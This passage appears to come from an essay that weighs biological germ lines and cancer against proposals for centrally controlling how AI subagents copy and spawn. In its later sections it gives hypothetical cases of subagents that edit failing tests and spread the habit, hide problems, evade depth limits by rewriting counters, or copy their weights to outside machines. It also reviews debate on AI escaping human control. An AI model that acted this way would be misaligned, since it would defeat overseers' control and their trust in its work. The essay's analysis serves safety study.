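The hypothesis also accounts for organisms that are hard to explain with the conflict theory. Plants, sponges and corals have low mitochondrial mutation rates and mammals have high ones, judging by how fast their mitochondrial DNA has changed over evolutionary time. The rate in plants is at least ten times lower than the average for nuclear genes, and in mammals it is 10 to 50 times higher than that average. The paper suggests that copying errors increased when some animals became active predators and had to replace their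 tissues faster. One group of sea anemone relatives offers some support, since its mitochondrial DNA changes unusually fast for its branch of the evolutionary tree and its larvae already have gonads.

This evidence is correlational, and groups with fast-changing mitochondria differ from plants and sponges in many other ways. The mutation rates in the simulations were also far higher than in most real organisms, but with a longer life cycle of 60 divisions, early segregation was favourable at rates about 100 times lower, so the general result does not depend on the extreme values. The explanation applies mainly to eggs, because sperm normally pass on no mitochondria. In the simulation, males gain an early germ line only because the same gene variant acts in both sexes.

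### Leaving the damaging work to other cells

Another explanation is the "dirty work" hypothesis. When cells release energy, they produce reactive forms of oxygen that can cause mutations. The hypothesis is that a body benefits if some cells do this work while others stay inactive and keep their DNA intact for reproduction. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, using self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete.

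Each program was a digital cell. Up to 25 cells formed a body, and a world held 400 bodies. Cells earned resources by performing logical operations, and a body reproduced once it had collected enough. The system then picked one eligible cell at random to found a new body, which replaced an existing one. All cells were eligible at first, but a mutation could add an instruction that made a cell and its descendants ineligible.

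Each time a cell performed any of the nine operations except one harmless one, every instruction in its program had a fixed chance of mutating. The experimenters set this chance at levels from zero to 7.5% and ran each level 30 times. At zero, ineligible cells remained rare. At 0.075%, they came to make up about 72% of the cells and did 99% of the damaging work. The average ineligible cell performed 64 damaging operations, compared with 0.6 for the average eligible cell. At the two highest levels, ineligible cells were again uncommon, because almost any damaging work destroyed the cell's program.

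In the runs at 0.075%, the division of labour came before sterility. Some eligible cells first took on most of the damaging work, and their lineages later became ineligible. To test whether this first step mattered, Goldsby and colleagues assigned damage to whichever eligible cell had suffered least, so that no eligible cell could avoid damage while others worked. The proportion of ineligible cells then reached only about 6%.

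The sterile cells, or soma, that evolved to protect reproductive cells from damage also gave the digital bodies new functions. In a further experiment, some operations were much more damaging than others. Soma evolved in 27 of 30 runs, and in 24 of those the bodies came to perform the most damaging operation. When the experimenters prevented cells from becoming sterile, bodies came to perform that operation in only three of 30 runs.

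Cheating became possible only after the soma had evolved. Goldsby and colleagues removed the blocking instruction from some cells, which could then found new bodies despite the damage they carried. These defectors increased at first because they had more chances of being picked, but selection between bodies eventually eliminated them. Bodies founded by a defector passed more damage to their offspring. The single-cell bottleneck and the small number of cell divisions in each body also limited how far defectors could spread within it.

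These experiments explain why a soma might evolve, but not why an animal would set its germ line apart early. Sponges have a soma but do not set their germ line apart early. Other explanations of the soma do not need cheats either. Cells of the volvocine algae cannot swim and divide at the same time, so a colony whose cells all divided together could sink out of the light. *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation* models a simple organism and finds three conditions for permanently sterile cells to evolve: changing from one cell type to another must put the organism at a disadvantage, even a few working cells must help it considerably, and it must be large enough.

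### The state of the question in 2026

The 2026 review by Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, accepts that conflict explains why selection can favour cells that give up reproduction. But it argues that this "does not fully explain" why evolution so often produces lasting limits on which cells can pass on their genes. It proposes that the soma controls transmission more generally, so that body cells can work, divide and mutate while only a few lineages carry mutations into the next generation. On this view, a germ line excludes many kinds of mutation, including those that cause cheating.

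The review also considers the view that most filtering happens before a new body forms, through selection among germ cells, gametes and fertilised eggs. It suggests that mutation rates could help distinguish this view from the dirty-work hypothesis. If the soma mainly absorbs damage, germ cells should have much lower mutation rates than body cells. If most filtering happens before the body forms, lowering the germ line's mutation rate further should bring diminishing benefits.

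Some measurements match the first prediction. In the ring-forming fungus, the germ line had fewer mutations than sterile tissue. In men, *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* found that mutations build up about eight times more slowly in sperm than in blood. The cells that produce sperm divide about 400 times by the age of 30, so infrequent division alone cannot explain how the human germ line is protected.

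Measurements of mutation rates in present-day germ lines are weak evidence of how germ lines began. Once a cell lineage is the only route to the next generation, selection will favour protecting its DNA, whatever caused it to separate. Present-day germ lines could therefore have low mutation rates even if they evolved because of conflict among cells.

### How much of the second premise survives

The second premise of the argument for AI collectives is that a germ line stops a cheating lineage from spreading between generations, because the soma leaves no descendants in the next generation. This effect does not depend on why germ lines evolved. Even if they evolved to preserve mitochondria, a selfish mutation that arises in an animal's skin after its germ line is set apart still cannot enter an egg.

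If germ lines evolved for another reason, however, their protection against cheats would be incidental. Selection for good mitochondria can favour extra cell divisions inside the germ line, even though new mutations can arise there at each division. It might also affect when the germ line separates from the soma, regardless of how early cheats appear. Biologists then couldn't assume that real germ lines are well designed to exclude cheats, and would have to measure how well each one does so.

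Evolutionary history also no longer supports the stronger claim that complex bodies depend on a germ line to control cheating. Early germ-line segregation is associated with more cell types only among animals, and at least three explanations fit that pattern. Plants, sponges and *Hydra* persist without early segregation. The germ line can still serve in an argument about AI as an example of how barring parts from reproduction removes one reward for cheating, but the success of animals with germ lines is weak evidence that complex collectives need to bar their parts from reproducing.

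## Cheating that a germ line does not stop

The second premise still holds for what one generation of bodies passes to the next, but it does not cover competition among cells during a single lifetime. Cancer is the most familiar result of that competition.

### Cancer and mutant clones in normal tissue

A cancer nearly always dies with the animal in which it arose, as does every other somatic lineage. Neither a tumour nor the healthy skin beside it therefore leaves descendants in the next generation. Selection among somatic cells depends on which cells divide faster or survive longer now. A mutation that speeds up division this month makes its lineage larger next month, even if that lineage dies with the animal decades later. So preventing somatic cells from leaving descendants in the next generation does nothing to slow a lineage that is growing in this one.

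Sequencing studies of healthy tissue show how common such growth is. *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (Martincorena, 2019) describes a study of normal, sun-exposed skin from four people aged 55 to 73. Each cell carried more than 10,000 mutations on average, most of them caused by ultraviolet light. About a quarter of the cells carried a driver mutation, which helps a cell's lineage spread. The skin contained thousands of mutant clones, each made up of the descendants of one such cell.

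Sunlight damages skin so heavily that skin might be a special case. Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, therefore examined the lining of the oesophagus, which sunlight does not reach. They cut normal tissue from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75 into 844 pieces of about two square millimetres and sequenced 74 cancer genes in each piece. The cells had about a tenth as many mutations as cells in sun-exposed skin, but driver mutations were more common. In the three donors under 40, between 1% and 6% of cells had a mutation in the gene *NOTCH1*. In the middle-aged and elderly donors, 12% to 80% of cells had a *NOTCH1* mutation and 2% to 37% had a mutation in the gene *TP53*, with some cells having both.

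A mutation can become common by chance, so the study compared mutations that change a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged. If neither kind affected a lineage's growth, both would reach a detectable size in the proportions that random mutation predicts. If protein-changing mutations are instead R times as common as predicted, the share of them that selection has carried to a detectable size is

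1 − 1/R

Across the 74 genes, R was about 8.6 for mutations that cut a protein short, so selection accounts for about 88% of them. R was about 2.2 for mutations that alter a single building block of a protein, so selection accounts for about 55% of those. Fourteen of the genes showed clear signs of selection when tested individually.

*Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, based on cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers. It found 46 genes under positive selection in the lining of the mouth and estimated that the samples contained about 62,000 driver mutations. In older people, 10% to 20% of cells carried one. Mutations in *NOTCH1* and *TP53* were three to four times less frequent than in the oesophagus, so the extent of somatic selection varies considerably between tissues.

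### How bodies limit somatic selection

Most of these clones never become cancers. A cancer usually needs several driver mutations in the same cell, and Martincorena points out that most cells in normal tissue have one or none. Larger clones are more dangerous because they have more cells that could acquire the next mutation. If each cell has a one-in-a-million chance per year of acquiring a second driver mutation, the chance that at least one cell does so in a year is 0.1% for a clone of 1,000 cells and nearly 10% for a clone of 100,000. Anything that keeps clones small therefore protects the body, even if it cannot stop them from forming.

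The genes that cancers lose indicate which other controls matter. The *TP53* protein can stop a damaged cell from dividing or cause it to die. On average across the nine donors, 5% to 10% of the normal oesophageal lining had a *TP53* mutation, compared with more than 90% of cancers of the same tissue. Immune surveillance seems to matter later. The genes *HLA-A* and *B2M* help a cell display fragments of its proteins, which immune cells check for abnormalities. Mutations in both genes often drive head and neck cancers, but Lawson and colleagues found little or no selection for them in the normal mouth. They suggest that losing these genes may help a lineage evade the immune system once a cancer is developing. Immune protection also carries a risk, because immune cells can themselves give rise to lymphomas.

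Competition among cells can also work in the body's favour. The review *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* describes an experiment in which mice were given a chemical that causes mutations. Small tumours formed in the oesophagus, but most of them disappeared because the surrounding tissue outcompeted them. The most common mutant clones in the human oesophagus may be fairly harmless as far as cancer is concerned. *NOTCH1* mutations occur in only about 10% of oesophageal squamous cancers, far less often than in the normal tissue of many older people, and *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that they impair tumour growth. Any benefit to the body is incidental, because selection among cells favours changes that benefit the cell, "independently of their impact on the organism", as Martincorena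 puts it. He suggests that the spread of mutant clones may gradually impair tissues and contribute to ageing, though this remains a hypothesis.

Selection between bodies favours these controls, but it is weaker against harm that comes after an animal has had most of its offspring. The controls also depend on the condition of the tissue. The review *Cancer as a disease of old age* describes how losing *TP53* gave oesophageal cells no advantage in healthy young mice, but gave them one after a low dose of radiation. In people, clones with *TP53* mutations appear mostly in old age.

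*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* adds that the first multicellular bodies would have had little trouble of this kind, because they were small and their cells divided only a few times. Cancer became a risk as larger bodies evolved. The review also warns against treating the stability of living species as evidence that conflict inside bodies does little harm, since lineages that conflict destroyed would not be here to study.

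Cancer limits the second premise and also counts against the fourth, because a part can gain from defecting long before there is a next generation. The rule proposed for AI would be stricter than a germ line in one respect, because a ban on copying and spawning would stop subagents from multiplying even during one job. A body has to let its somatic cells divide, since skin and the oesophagus lose cells constantly. But the ban would not remove anything else that a subagent could gain before the job ended.

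### Selfish selection in the testis

The stem cells that produce sperm keep dividing throughout a man's adult life. They sit in narrow tubes in the testis, and if a mutation helps one replace its neighbours, its descendants spread along the tube and supply more of the sperm. Geneticists call this selfish selection. Early segregation cannot prevent it, because all the competing cells already belong to the germ line. Lewontin's three conditions hold among these cells as they do among skin cells, but a child can inherit a mutation that spreads among the sperm stem cells.

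Researchers already knew of 13 genes whose mutations spread this way and cause severe developmental disorders. Selfish selection makes some of these disorders up to 1,000 times as common at birth as they would otherwise be, and older fathers have more affected children. *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* extended the search to nearly all protein-coding genes, using 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75. It found 40 genes under positive selection, 31 of them new.

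Across all the genes, R in the formula above was 1.07, so selection accounted for about 6.5% of the protein-changing substitutions in the sperm. Among genes that are highly active while sperm develop, R was 1.25, and among genes that are inactive at that time it was 0.98, or no detectable selection. This pattern fits competition among the stem cells of the testis. Mutations also became more common with age:

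| Share of sperm with | At age 30 | At age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| a known driver mutation | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| a likely disease-causing mutation | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| a likely disease-causing mutation, as expected without selection | 0.73% | 1.6% |

At both ages, disease-causing mutations were nearly three times as common as expected from random mutation. Known driver mutations explain only about half of the excess, and the study attributes much of the rest to unidentified driver genes. These figures are for sperm, not children. Some of the mutations probably prevent fertilisation or end the pregnancy, and most fathers are younger than the men in the study, whose average age was 53.

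The single-cell bottleneck then exposes the mutations that do reach a child to selection between people, since a child with a serious disorder is less likely to have children later. The study found 31 genes for which disabling mutations were unusually common in sperm. In a genetic database of about 126,000 people, such mutations were rarer than expected for 27 of these genes, so selection between people had been removing them.

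In the other four genes, disabling mutations were more common in the population than expected. The study's explanation is that the testis adds them faster than selection between people removes them. Suppose a mutation newly arises in one birth in 100,000, and selfish selection raises this to three. If carriers have half as many children as other people, the mutation settles at about six carriers per 100,000 people, because each generation then loses three carriers and gains three new ones. If carriers have only 1% fewer children, it settles at about 300 per 100,000. A selfish mutation that does little harm can therefore become fairly common despite the bottleneck.

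Sperm still have fewer driver mutations than many tissues. Between 1% and 3% of sperm from middle-aged and older men carry a known driver mutation, compared with often 30% to 50% of cells in the skin, the oesophagus and the lining of the womb. The study suggests that two features of the testis limit selfish clones: a low mutation rate, and narrow tubes that leave a clone little room to spread. Separation from the soma provides neither, so a germ line needs its own controls. The second premise therefore has to allow for germ cells that compete at the expense of the offspring, even though a germ line keeps out cheats that arise in the soma.

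### Cancers that spread between animals

A few cancers have outlived the animals in which they began. Their cells spread to other animals and grow there, like infectious parasites. *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra* counts 14 such cancers in the wild: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and 11 in bivalves (shellfish such as clams and mussels). Other counts differ slightly, and biologists may not have found them all.

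Genetic tests show that these are continuous cell lineages. The tumours' DNA matches from one animal to another. If each animal had developed its own cancer, the tumour's DNA would match that animal's, apart from new mutations. Each lineage began in a single founder animal, as *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams* explains, and has outlived it.

To spread like this, a cancer has to reach another body and then avoid rejection by the immune system. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* describes how the known lineages do both. The dog cancer is a genital tumour that spreads during mating. Devils spread theirs by biting each other's faces. In bivalves, the cells travel through seawater, and the animals probably take them in while filter-feeding. In dogs and devils, the cancer cells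 reduce the surface molecules that would let the immune system recognise them as foreign. Low genetic diversity among the first hosts may also have helped, because an immune system is less likely to reject cells that resemble those of its own body.

The older of the two devil cancers shows how much damage a somatic lineage can do once it can spread between animals. It began more than 25 years ago in a female, in a type of cell that wraps around nerve fibres, and has spread across more than 90% of Tasmania, according to *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers*. Devil facial tumour disease has reduced devil populations by as much as 80%, according to *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)*. The second devil cancer, discovered in 2014, began in a male. A clam cancer has recently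 travelled much further. *Atlantic to Pacific* traces a severe outbreak in Puget Sound, on the west coast of North America, to cancer cells from the east coast.

An ordinary cancer starts anew in each animal, so whatever its cells evolve is lost when the host dies. A transmissible cancer carries its mutations into new hosts, so selection can keep improving its ability to infect. According to the hydra paper, the older devil cancer seems to be turning into a parasite that evolves together with its host.

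These cancers contradict the literal wording of the second premise, since each is a somatic lineage with living descendants in later generations. They bypassed the germ line, and the barriers they had to overcome were distance and immune rejection, which don't depend on how an animal makes its gametes. Those barriers evidently work well, since so few examples are known among all animals. But a germ line blocks only inheritance through eggs and sperm, and a comparable rule for AI would cover only the routes that the central process controls. An agent that copied its weights to an outside machine would be beyond that control.

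### Germ-line takeover in sea squirts

When two colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* fuse, the somatic cells of one may support the other's gametes. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023) describes how this happens. A colony consists of many small bodies that share blood vessels, and each week a new set of bodies grows from buds to replace the old. Over about 48 hours, germ-line stem cells travel through the blood to the new buds, where some settle and produce gametes. If two colonies have fused, their stem cells compete for the same places in the buds.

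In 15% of the pairs that Fentress and De Tomaso tested, every testis they sampled from the fused pair came from one colony's stem cells. The same strain won each time they repeated a pairing, and the ability to win is heritable. When researchers transplant only the germ cells from a winning strain into a losing one, those cells still take over, so the ability belongs to the germ cells themselves. In laboratory tests, the winners' cells moved faster and in larger clusters, so they may win partly by reaching the new buds first.

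A germ-line takeover can continue after fused colonies are separated. The review *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes colonies that researchers separated after only a few days of fusion. Some kept producing their former partner's offspring for 15 rounds of budding, and a few produced none of their own. In other cases, one colony absorbs the other's body after they fuse. According to *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism*, the absorbed colony's germ cells often survive and take over some or all of the remaining colony's gonads, so all of that colony's offspring may carry the absorbed colony's genes.

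Here two germ lines compete, and no somatic cell becomes a germ cell. Howe and colleagues do not list sea squirts among the groups with early segregation, but Fentress and De Tomaso report that *Botryllus* sets its germ cells apart early in the embryo and that they stay separate from the soma. Early segregation does not protect the losing colony, and it means that the colony's somatic cells can reproduce only through a germ line that an outsider may replace. Colonies are protected mainly by a recognition gene, because two colonies fuse only if they share at least one variant of it. The second premise thus assumes that the germ line a body supports is still its own.

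### Selection without reproduction

In all of these examples, cells spread by dividing. Some philosophers and biologists argue that natural selection does not require reproduction, and Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, built a simulation to show how selection could work without it. Instead of inheritance from parent to offspring, they require only "memory", meaning that the mix of types in a population stays fairly stable over time. Reproduction is one way to achieve this.

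The simulation has two types of unit, A and B, which share a small region. Neither can produce other units. The region produces both at random, much as a chemical reaction keeps yielding the same molecules. An extinction removes every unit at regular intervals. But while units exist, they can change the region so that it later produces more of their own type, and this change outlasts the extinction. Biologists call this niche construction, and their usual example is a beaver's dam, which benefits later beavers.

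Papale and colleagues first gave B twice A's rate of production but let only A alter the region. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B could also alter the region, but half as effectively, A still came to dominate, though it took longer.

They then tested persistence by giving both types the same rate of production but letting each B last 20 time steps and each A only ten. If neither type alters the region, the number of units present settles at roughly

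units produced per step × steps that each unit lasts

so there should be about two Bs for every A. In the simulation, B did become the more common type after every extinction. This is selection by persistence in its simplest form, in which one type becomes more common only because its members last longer. But the advantage does not build up. Each extinction removes it, and B has to regain it from zero.

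The changes to the region do build up, and they could outweigh persistence. When only A could alter the region, it quickly became dominant even though its units lasted half as long. When both could alter it but A was twice as effective, the two types ended up about equally common. Another simulation linked 100 regions, only one of which produced A at the start. Each unit had a 1% chance of drifting to a neighbouring region during an extinction. A was the majority after 20 extinctions and had almost replaced B after 35.

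These results show that selection without reproduction is possible, but not how often it occurs. Papale and colleagues programmed A to increase its own production, and they had the origin of life in mind rather than cells in a body. No new types arise in the simulation, so it cannot show complex traits evolving. Critics could say that the linked regions reproduce, because a region full of A can turn its neighbour into another such region. Papale and colleagues describe these regions as multiplying. But in the simulations with a single region, no unit has a parent, and extinctions remove every unit before the next ones appear.

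The first premise, that a cheat spreads if it leaves more descendants, remains true, but the simulation shows that a type can also spread by lasting longer or by causing something else to make more of its kind. A ban on reproduction would have no effect in this simulation, because nothing in it reproduces. Stopping A from taking over would require resetting the region at each extinction or preventing the region's condition from affecting what it produces.

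A ban on self-copying would still allow similar cheating in an AI collective. Suppose an orchestrator shuts down the subagents that report problems and keeps the others running. Subagents that hide their problems then become a larger share of the running subagents, even though none has been copied. If they also leave notes that lead the orchestrator to start more agents with similar instructions, their behaviour can continue after they stop running.

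### The value of entering the germ line

Early segregation ends inheritance through the soma, but cells can still compete within a lifetime, and they now gain more by belonging to the germ line. In the earlier example of a body with 1,024 cells, if every cell is equally likely to supply gametes, each cell's lineage supplies about 0.1% of them on average. If the body instead sets aside four cells as its germ line, each of the four supplies 25% on average, 256 times the earlier share, and the other 1,020 supply none.

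Segregation thus concentrates reproduction in a few cells. A mutation that makes a somatic cell divide faster no longer gets into any more gametes, but one that helps a cell enter the germ line, or displace cells already there, can get into a great many. Cells compete for this larger share of the gametes in both selfish selection in the testis and germ-line takeover in sea squirts. Howe and colleagues suggest that early segregation itself may have begun through such competition. How often it occurs depends on how much a cell's own genes can influence which cells supply the gametes. If the embryo sets aside its germ cells before many mutations have arisen, or by signals that a single cell cannot alter, cells have little to compete over at that stage.

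Letting only one central process copy, start and retrain agents would concentrate influence in a similar way. That process would determine which behaviour carried over into later agents, so an agent that could affect its choices would gain more than one that only did its own job well.

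## Central control of copying and spawning

When a subagent copies itself, it copies its weights, but when it spawns another agent, it usually only sends a request to a server. The new agents inherit different things in the two cases, and controlling them centrally requires different methods. The argument for limiting subagents nonetheless treats copying and spawning alike, as counterparts of cell division.

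### Cell division, self-copying and spawning

To copy itself, an agent needs access to the files that hold its weights or program, and a computer where the copy can run independently. Spawning another agent only requires it to write instructions and send them to the server that holds the model. If the server rejects the request, no new instance starts.

| | Cell division | Self-copying | Spawning |
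|---|---|---|---|
| What doubles | The cell's DNA and the rest of its contents | The weights or program | Nothing that the agent holds; the server runs the stored weights once more |
| What can vary | The DNA, mostly through copying errors | The files, if the agent edits them; plain copying is almost free of errors | The instructions, the tools and sometimes the choice of model |
| What the new one inherits | The parent's DNA, including its mutations | Everything in the copied files | Whatever the parent writes in the instructions or shares in files |
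| Who decides | The cell's own controls, which respond to signals from the body | The agent, once it has the files and a computer | The agent asks, and whoever runs the server can refuse |

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to reproduce. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes his design, which has three core parts and a blueprint of the whole machine. If an engineer adds a fourth part and includes it in the blueprint, all the machine's descendants inherit its function. A random change to the blueprint can make the offspring sterile if it damages the core, but a change that affects only the extra part gives them a new heritable trait. Offspring don't inherit changes made to the machine but not to its blueprint.

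A self-copying agent's blueprint is the file that holds its weights or program. A subagent that spawns another has no such file to pass on, so it passes on only the instructions it writes.

Suppose the refunds subagent, one of ten working on an online shop, starts three more instances to handle card refunds, store credit and foreign currencies. There are now 13 subagents, all with the same weights. If the refunds subagent gives the new instances only a description of their tasks, they inherit nothing that distinguishes it from the other nine, so it would be misleading to call them its offspring rather than extra workers.

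But suppose the refunds subagent has begun editing tests that its code cannot pass, and tells the three new instances to do the same. Four of the 13 subagents now edit tests, or 31%, up from 10%. If each of the three then starts three more with the same instruction, the share rises to 13 of 22, or 59%. Lewontin's three conditions all hold within this job, though nobody has changed or copied any model weights. The subagents differ in their instructions, those that edit tests start more instances, and the new instances receive the same instruction.

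If only the orchestrator may start instances, the refunds subagent must ask it for help. The orchestrator can then write fresh instructions for each new instance, so that the instance doesn't inherit the advice to edit tests. If it instead pastes the subagent's request into the new instructions, the advice spreads as before. Central control of spawning therefore has to cover what new instances receive as well as who starts them, although checking their instructions is much harder than counting instances.

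### Weights as genome and prompts as epigenome

The preprint *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proposes a more detailed mapping between cells and agents. It pairs the genome with a model's weights, and the epigenome with the system prompt and retrieval. The epigenome is the set of chemical marks that affect which genes a cell uses without changing its DNA sequence. The system prompt is the standing instructions an instance receives, and retrieval means looking up documents and adding them to the context.

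The mapping fits the ten subagents in some ways. They all run on the same weights, but their prompts make one a checkout specialist and another a refunds specialist, much as epigenetic marks help make one cell a nerve cell and another a skin cell. A prompt changes how an instance responds without changing the weights.

The analogy fits inheritance less well. When a liver cell divides, its daughters keep many of its epigenetic marks and so remain liver cells, but mammals erase most of these marks in the germ line and the early embryo. Prompts are not reset this way unless a developer builds in a reset. A prompt can pass unchanged through any number of spawnings, or a subagent can rewrite all of it in one step. It can also spell out a complete strategy, such as how to edit tests without attracting attention. Among subagents that run the same model, every inherited difference lies outside the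 weights, so a rule that protected only the weights, as the "genome", would miss all of these differences.

Banu's mathematics does not bear on this problem, because it describes how components exchange signals. It represents each component as

P(y) = Σ yᴵ⁽ᵒ⁾, summed over all outputs o

where I(o) is the set of inputs that the component can receive after output o, and y stands for whatever it does next. Suppose a subagent can either run the tests, which pass or fail, or ask the orchestrator a question, which can bring back yes, no or wait. The first output allows two inputs and the second allows three, so P(y) = y² + y³. A gene has the same form, with proteins as outputs and regulatory molecules as inputs. The formula records nothing about where a component came from or what its successors will inherit.

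Banu's preprint describes a correspondence between the interfaces of cells and agents, and doesn't claim that the two share mechanisms or fail in the same ways. It matches the system prompt with the epigenome in one table and with a gene's interface in another. This inconsistency is harmless if the aim is to borrow designs from biology, but someone deciding which parts of an agent to guard against unwanted inheritance needs a definite answer. For spawned subagents, those parts are mainly the instructions and shared files.

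### Limits on depth, number and budget

A developer can restrict spawning without forbidding it by setting a depth limit, which is the maximum number of spawnings between the orchestrator and any instance. With a limit of one, only the orchestrator can start subagents. If the orchestrator starts ten subagents and each subagent may start three more, there can be at most ten subagents in total with a limit of one, 40 with two, 130 with three and 400 with four.

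The developer could instead cap the total number of subagents. A cap of 20 would stop the growth early, but the subagent that spawns fastest could take many of the limited places. If the refunds subagent starts ten instances before any other subagent asks for help, and all ten follow its advice to edit tests, 11 of the 20 subagents will edit tests. To prevent this, the central process would also have to allocate the places, for example by limiting how many each subagent can request.

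A budget limits how much work an agent can do, which developers often measure in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Banu proves that an agent that starts with a budget R and uses at least c of it on each step can take at most R/c steps. For example, a subagent with a million tokens that uses at least 2,000 on each step can take at most 500 steps. The proof assumes that nothing replenishes the budget and that the agent cannot indefinitely take steps that use none of it.

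Spawning can break the first assumption. If the refunds subagent and its three helpers share one budget of a million tokens, they can take at most 500 steps in total. If each new instance gets its own million tokens, they can take 2,000, and without a limit on spawning depth or the number of instances, the total has no upper bound. So a budget limits spawning only if new instances draw on what their parent has left.

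A depth limit also has a counterpart in cells. In many kinds of cell, the ends of the chromosomes, called telomeres, shorten as the cell divides, which limits how many times a lineage can divide. Banu pairs telomeres with a counter that limits an agent's operations, but a depth limit is a closer match because it counts generations. Most cancers escape the cellular limit by restoring their telomeres. The server has to keep the count of generations, because a subagent whose depth was recorded only in its instructions could escape the limit in a similar way, by writing a lower number in the next instance's instructions.

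These limits apply only to requests that pass through the developer's server. A self-copy on an outside machine has no depth counter or token budget unless whoever controls that machine adds one.

### Hendrycks and the evolutionary case for control

If agents could copy themselves beyond a developer's control, natural selection might shape what they become. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI populations would satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that selection would distort them in ways that harm people. He describes many agents acting at once, with those that are better at spreading becoming more common, as an invasive species does. He contrasts this with the more familiar fear of a single powerful system that escapes from a laboratory and pursues one goal to the extreme. He notes that pursuing power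 to the extreme could even reduce an agent's fitness.

Hendrycks concludes that the three conditions make the risk a question of degree rather than speculation. They establish that selection would occur, but not which traits it would favour. Farmed sheep, for example, meet all three conditions because they vary, inherit their wool from their parents and leave different numbers of lambs, yet the farmer decides which of them breed.

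In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask whether AI could bring about another major evolutionary transition. Szathmáry is one of the two biologists behind the theory of major transitions. The paper distinguishes a "breeder" scenario from an "ecosystem" scenario. In the breeder scenario, people decide which traits count as success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The paper reports that selfish replication in ecosystem conditions reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems. It recommends, among other things, restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material.

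*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, puts the main recommendation more strongly: human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be centralised and "needs to be absolute and complete". This is because imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

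Suppose 1,000 agents each try to make an unauthorised copy, and ten of them belong to a variant that hides its copies better. The controls stop 99% of ordinary attempts but only 90% of the variant's, so the variant is ten times as likely to succeed. If the successful copies then try to copy themselves, the variant's share rises from 1% to 9% after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. Stricter controls might stop 99.9% of ordinary attempts and 95% of the variant's. Far fewer copies would escape, but the variant's advantage would grow from tenfold to fiftyfold.

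Besides a gap in the controls, the calculation requires that agents differ in their ability to escape, that their copies inherit the difference, and that those copies keep copying. If a subagent gets past a spawning limit but every instance stops at the end of the job and leaves nothing behind, selection cannot continue into the next job. It may continue for many more rounds among agents that can copy themselves onto outside machines.

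Even complete control over copying might not keep AI systems controllable. Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits such as milk or wool, which have little effect on an animal's ability to escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and evade control. Breeding would then make AI harder to control over time, the opposite of what happened with livestock. This depends on whether developers can select for obedience as effectively as for ability.

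According to the release, a system could harm people without being more intelligent than they are. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

### Boudry's reply and the comparison with domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development can meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they use a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who revised Lewontin's conditions, to argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent planners direct the process from above, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. Because AI developers can choose docile systems to develop further, Boudry and Friederich doubt that even ruthless competition between companies would necessarily favour selfish AI.

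Human Progress compares this process to domestication, which it defines by control over reproduction. An animal is domesticated if people choose its mates, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated. Dog breeders have usually prevented dogs that attack people from having puppies, so the dogs that reproduced were those that people preferred.

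Domestication suggests a further reason for central control. Breeders can choose which traits become common by deciding which animals or plants reproduce, and an orchestrator that controls copying could do the same with subagents. This goes beyond the fourth premise, which is only that reserving copying for a central process removes a subagent's reward for defecting. However, an orchestrator that chose which subagents to copy by test results alone could still spread the habit of editing tests to pass them.

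Boudry then responded to the PNAS article in Quillette. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he welcomes its distinction between breeders and ecosystems as similar to his own and argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that the digital experiments in which parasites and cheats evolved took place in isolated test environments. The experiments are good evidence of what open-ended selection can produce, but they do not show that commercial AI is now subject to it. The PNAS article describes some recent techniques as "edging closer" to such selection, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which self-improving agents evolve.

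In *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS in July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer a short version of Boudry's criticism. They defend their warning on several grounds, including the precautionary principle, by which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, so they could miss rare but catastrophic failures.

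Suppose a model fails badly on one task in 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If users then give the model a million tasks, about 100 of them will go badly. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that judging AI by behaviour carries some risk, but replies that breeders judged dogs this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring than it seems because a badly behaved dog is only one animal, while a developer can run the same flawed model in thousands of places at once. Many instances may then fail under the same conditions.

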